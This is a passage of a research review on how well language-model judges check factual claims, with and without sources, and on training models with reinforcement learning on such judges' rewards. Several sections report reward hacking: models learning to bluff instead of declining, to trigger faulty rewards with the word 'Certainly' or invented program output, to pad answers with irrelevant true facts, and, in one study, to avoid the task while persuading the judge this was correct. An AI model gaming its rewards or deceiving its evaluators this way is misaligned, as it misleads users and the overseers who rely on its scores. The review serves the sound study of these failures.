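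Adding Google search made results slightly worse in most cases. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. With Llama, it rose from 52.9% to 55.2%, but this was the only one of six comparisons in which search helped. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading text. JudgeBench's college-level questions also seem poorly suited to search, because no single page is likely to settle them. Search worked much better for Badshah and colleagues, perhaps because their questions and answers were short.

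Searching can also leave a judge less certain. This happened on 14–29% of items in Badshah and colleagues' tests, most often when a question needed several facts or sources disagreed. Sometimes the search results contained the decisive evidence and the judge still got the verdict wrong, for example because the page's wording didn't exactly match the answer's.

### When the evidence contradicts memory

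A judge may read the evidence and still grade from memory. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges grade answers against a correct reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann. The judge should then mark Lehmann as correct, because its job is to grade against the reference it receives. Half of the answers matched the reference, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

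The table shows accuracy with the original reference and with a random replacement of the same type, such as another person's name.

| Judge | Natural Questions | SciQ (science questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% to 64.2% | 96.0% to 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5% to 69.7% | 98.6% to 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 98.7% to 91.5% | 99.0% to 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% to 95.7% | 97.6% to 95.3% |

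These models can easily compare two short texts, as their scores with the original references show. To test whether memory caused the failures, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge got wrong and used its own wrong answer as the new reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the swapped-in person was famous rather than obscure, and when the fact was stable rather than fast-changing.

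A judge that rejects a false reference is, in a way, right about the facts, and a fact-checker shouldn't accept every page it finds. Many of the random swaps were also absurd, which gave the judges good reason to reject them. Rejecting a reference is more dangerous when the judge's memory is out of date. If a search result names a town's new mayor and the judge's memory still has the old one, rejecting the result causes the error that the search should prevent. The small effect for fast-changing facts is encouraging, because judges seem to accept evidence more readily on subjects where their memory is weaker.

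### Does reasoning help more with sources present?

A judge with a source in view can compare texts. Reasoning ought to help more with this than with recall because, as in checking a proof, everything the judge needs may be on the page. Lee and colleagues' results partly support this. When the reference changed, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost 14 points on SciQ and the ordinary version lost 49, though the two may also differ in training.

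Telling a model without built-in reasoning to think step by step had mixed effects. It reduced GPT-4o's loss on Natural Questions from 13 points to 8 with plausible swaps, but increased the loss on SciQ from 49 points to 66 with random swaps. The researchers found that when a reference clashed badly with the model's beliefs, writing out reasoning made the model rely on those beliefs even more.

The largest direct test comes from Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, published in October 2026. Their benchmark has 1,160 cases, each with a question, a set of retrieved documents and an answer with citations. The judge works through up to six checks:

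1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two documents support it?
3. Do those documents have independent origins?
4. Did the answer notice any conflict between sources?
5. Did it state an agreed claim at the right strength, or say which sources disagree?
6. If sources conflict, did it weigh their authority, date and consistency?

The first check an answer fails determines its label, and an answer that passes every check gets a 7. The table shows how often judges gave exactly the right label at the lowest and highest thinking settings tested.

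| Judge | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.3% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.6% | 76.0% |
| Hy3 | 63.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6% | 50.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30.1% | 21.9% |

With the documents in view, reasoning raised four judges' scores by 12 to 27 points, much more than it usually does when judges check facts from memory. It lowered the other three judges' scores by 8 to 10 points, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't fully grasped the order of the checks can reason past the point where it should stop. The gains may be smaller on simple claims, because the six checks are more complicated than comparing one date with one web page.

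The benchmark measures how well an answer uses its sources, not whether the answer is true. An answer that cites two independent newspapers can still be wrong if both made the same mistake. But the checks catch a problem that a simple search would miss. For example, three travel websites that date the Tresvik bridge to 1937 are weak evidence if two of them copied the third. The researchers examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a correctness check. In 85 of them, several cited pages traced back to the same original source. Another 32 failed to mention a conflict between sources.

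Zhao and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on the six checks. Its accuracy rose from 38.3% to 83.9%, close to the 86.6% of the best untrained model, which has 80 times as many parameters. A small judge can improve this much because it learns to read the evidence and doesn't need to have stored the facts.

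## What happens when a model is trained on such a judge's verdicts?

A model trained on a judge's scores learns to write whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge can tell true claims from false ones, training favours true claims. If it can't, its scores still vary with other features, such as how confident or detailed the answer is, and training favours those instead.

A common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) shows how this works. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt and the judge gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The program then calculates each answer's advantage:

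$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers that score above their group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely, so only differences within the group matter. Suppose eight answers give eight different opening years for the Tresvik bridge, and the judge cannot tell which is right. Which year scores higher is then random, and the effects on the weights largely cancel out over many groups. But if the judge gives slightly higher scores to answers that mention a ferry, it does so in every group, and the effects add up.

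### When guessing pays

In this invented example, a claim earns +1 if the judge accepts it and −1 if not, and declining to answer earns 0. The questions are about facts absent from the judge's weights, and the judge accepts 90% of confident claims about them, whether true or false. The model being trained guesses right 10% of the time.

| Response | Average reward from a judge that is always right | Average reward from the judge in the example |
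| --- | --- | --- |
| Assert a guess | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Decline to answer | 0 | 0 |

Training on the example judge's verdicts teaches the model to assert an answer rather than decline. Right and wrong guesses both earn 0.8 on average, so the reward carries no information about which guesses are true. If seven answers in a group assert and one honestly declines, the group averages 0.7, and the one that declines scores well below that.

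Real judges usually do better than this. Let $t$ be the share of true claims a judge accepts, $f$ the share of false claims it accepts, and $p$ the model's chance of being right. Asserting pays better than declining if the judge accepts more than half of the model's claims, which happens when

$$p > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - f}{t - f}$$

With a perfect judge, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the tests by Tu and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o accepted 89% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones when it saw only the answers. With those rates, the threshold falls to about 34%. Qwen3-8B accepted 50% of wrong answers, so with that judge the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. These acceptance rates are averages over many questions, and the threshold is probably even lower for obscure facts.

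### Paying a model to decline

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, tested how a model's behaviour changes with the reward for declining to answer. The model earned +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and it gained or lost a point for its output format. GPT-4o-mini also split the reasoning trace into single facts and checked each against an external knowledge base, and the model earned the share of facts that the knowledge base supported. The study therefore shows how the reward for declining matters even when the judge is grounded in evidence.

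The table shows results on 300 SimpleQA questions for a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The share of right answers is 100% minus the shares of wrong and declined answers.

| Reward used in training | Wrong | Declined | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Format and facts in the trace | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
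| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three parts | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| All three, but −1 for declining | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

When declining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, training no longer helped. The model declined more often early in training, then learned to guess.

The improvement came almost entirely from declining to answer, since the model never got more than six of the 300 questions right. Checking the facts in the trace contributed little. On its own, this check didn't reduce wrong answers, and adding it to the other two parts lowered them by only 3 points, which could easily be chance with 300 questions. On a Chinese version of the test, adding it raised wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. The benefit of the full reward also looks smaller in repeated tests. When Ren and colleagues averaged five more random responses per SimpleQA question, wrong answers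 fell by 14 points instead of 20, from 62.5% to 48.3%.

### Which errors in a reward do harm?

A reward can contain many errors and still teach a model the right thing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and code. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the judge's reward $r$ be 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, its average reward is

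$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f + (t - f)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the first term. The strength of the remaining signal depends on $J = t - f$. When $J$ is positive, errors of this kind mostly slow learning down. When $J$ is zero, as in the guessing example, the model learns nothing about which answers are right. When $J$ is negative, training makes the model worse.

Some models can tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. In one of the surveyed studies, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%.

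*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. The chance of a systematic error also depends on the question or on how the answer is written, so a model may learn to trigger it. The researchers trained small models on sums with several decimal numbers, where a program could check every answer, and deliberately added errors to the reward.

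Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. So did rejecting correct answers written in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm:

- **Any answer containing "Certainly" passed.** The model learned to open with the word and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% with a correct reward.
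- **Any answer containing "python" passed.** The model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.
- **Any answer close to the correct one passed.** By about step 50 almost every answer earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

A judge that trusts confident writing makes the same kind of error as the reward that accepts "Certainly", and one that accepts 1937 because it is close to 1931 resembles the last case. The share of wrong answers accepted at the start didn't predict how training turned out. Training could collapse even when that share was very low, because the model later learned to produce whatever triggered the error.

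Noise in a judge's verdicts is therefore fairly harmless if it is unrelated to the answer's style and $J$ is positive. Even then, if the model can decline to answer, the judge shouldn't lean towards accepting, because accepting too many false claims lowers the confidence at which the model will guess. Noise may also do more harm when a model is learning facts than when it is learning arithmetic. Thousands of noisy rewards can all reinforce the same method of addition, but correct verdicts on other bridges do little to offset a wrong belief about this one.

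Some errors depend on the question but give the model nothing to exploit. One study in the survey replaced correct answers with the model's own wrong ones, roughly as a judge would if it shared the model's false beliefs. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

If the error rates are known, it's possible to correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction that makes the reward right on average. In the notation used here, the corrected reward is

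$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

For absent facts, the denominator is zero, so the correction can't recover any signal. Another common safeguard penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that this penalty can prevent an extreme collapse but can't make up for a misleading reward.

### The case for judging without sources

The main advantage of ungrounded judges is that they avoid slow searches. VeriScore, which checks an answer claim by claim against search results, originally took about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but the checking alone needed 32 high-end graphics processors.

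An ungrounded judge can also catch errors about well-known facts, which may be most of the errors in ordinary use. Catching these errors can improve a model overall, as another invented example shows. Of 1,000 questions, 800 concern facts the judge can use, and it always judges answers to these correctly. The other 200 concern facts absent from its weights, and it accepts 90% of claims about them. Rewards are the same as in the guessing example.

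| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts the judge can use | 640 right, 160 wrong | 720 right, 80 wrong |
| Absent facts | 10 right, 90 wrong, 100 declined | 20 right, 180 wrong |
| All right answers | 650 | 740 |
| All wrong answers | 250 | 260 |
| Average reward | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Training halved the errors on facts the judge could use, but the model stopped declining to answer, and the total number of wrong answers rose slightly. The average reward reflects only the improvement. Most of the errors are now about obscure subjects, where users are probably least able to spot them.

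If reasoning lets a judge recall half of its latent facts, $J$ for those facts rises from zero to 0.5, and training starts to reward right answers about them.

### A judge's score against a search-based reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared a language-model judge with two search-based rewards. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real chatbot prompts that called for factual answers.

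Their own method, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, works in four steps:

1. Before training, a program searches Google using an existing answer to each prompt and saves up to ten web pages. It drops prompts with fewer than three.
2. During training, the model writes an answer, and the program picks the eight passages from the saved pages that best match it.
3. Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, the answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
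4. The answer earns 0 if anything in it contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise.

An invented detail can still score 1 if the passages don't mention the subject. But declining to answer also scores 1, so bluffing never scores higher than admitting ignorance, unlike in the guessing example.

One baseline used VeriScore's share of supported claims as the reward. Another used a language-model judge that scored overall quality from 0 to 10. Two other baselines did not use reinforcement learning. One trained the model to imitate the most factual of eight answers, and the other trained it to prefer more factual answers to less factual ones.

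The table shows the share of false claims in long answers and the share of wrong short answers when the model could decline to answer, each averaged over two tests, and the average score on ten tests of general skills.

| Model and training | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | General skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| Imitation | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 |
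| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| Language-model judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.2% | 68.7% | 58.7 |
| Imitation | 63.8% | 69.2% | 57.4 |
| Preference pairs | 58.7% | 68.5% | 58.1 |
| Language-model judge | 68.1% | 67.2% | 56.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 57.5 |
| Binary reward | 37.7% | 41.9% | 58.2 |

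Training on the judge's scores made long answers slightly less accurate and short ones slightly more accurate, but the researchers report no margins of error for these changes. The search-based rewards reduced errors far more.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing training on an ungrounded judge. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues don't say whether the judge saw the documents or whether it reasoned before scoring, though in a printed example it gives a reason with its score. They also asked it to rate overall quality rather than accuracy alone. In the printed example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1, a small gain even if scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The judge may have recognised many errors but given them little weight, so the result doesn't show how well a judge asked only about accuracy would do.

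The binary reward worked mainly by making the model more selective. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). After training, the 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions. When told to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't erased its knowledge.

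### How models game a factuality score

A model can exploit a reward even when the judge has access to evidence. When Chen, Asai and colleagues gave the same checker the passages and asked it to rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the trained model learned to write in styles that the checker rated more highly. With the binary reward, the model could also drift towards short, uninformative answers if the penalty for departing from its original behaviour was too weak.

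Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe two ways to raise a score that measures only the share of claims that are true. A model can write less, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. It can also write true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

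They therefore designed a reward with three parts. If $T$ is the number of claims in an answer and $F$ the number that the search results support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer over the original model's and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's.

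| Parts of the reward | True claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

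The most accurate model was also the least helpful, because it filled its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Including the judge fixed most of this but lowered accuracy by a few points. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote its own answer to the question before comparing the two. A small judge without sources can therefore be useful in training if a search checks the facts and the judge only has to assess relevance and helpfulness. The final results were also measured with VeriScore, with different models doing the checking, and no people verified the claims.

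### Training on judges that reason

Judges that reason can still reward a model for deceiving them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to match those scores. They then trained three small models on the judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b assess the results.

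Nearly all the trained models eventually earned close to the top score from the judge that trained them. When that judge didn't reason, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models rose at first and then fell, and using a larger judge only delayed the fall. When the judge reasoned, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising, which looked like real improvement. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was the right response. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

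The study measured approval by a stronger judge, so it doesn't show whether the answers became more or less factually accurate. It shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. The largest judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but gpt-oss-120b gave lower scores to the models trained with it. Reasoning helped only when the judges had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces. Judges that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone led to the same decline as judges without reasoning.

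Gupta and Joshi report other signs that judges become less reliable as the models they assess change. One judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In another study, researchers trained a model on a weak judge's assessments of medical answers. Early in training, the judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met, and this later rose to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

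Reference answers seem to make this kind of training much safer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained models on factual questions and used Qwen2.5-72B to check each answer against a reference, allowing for differences in wording. The judge's agreement with people rose from 89% to 95% over training. In a sample of 200 answers, it accepted none that people had rejected.
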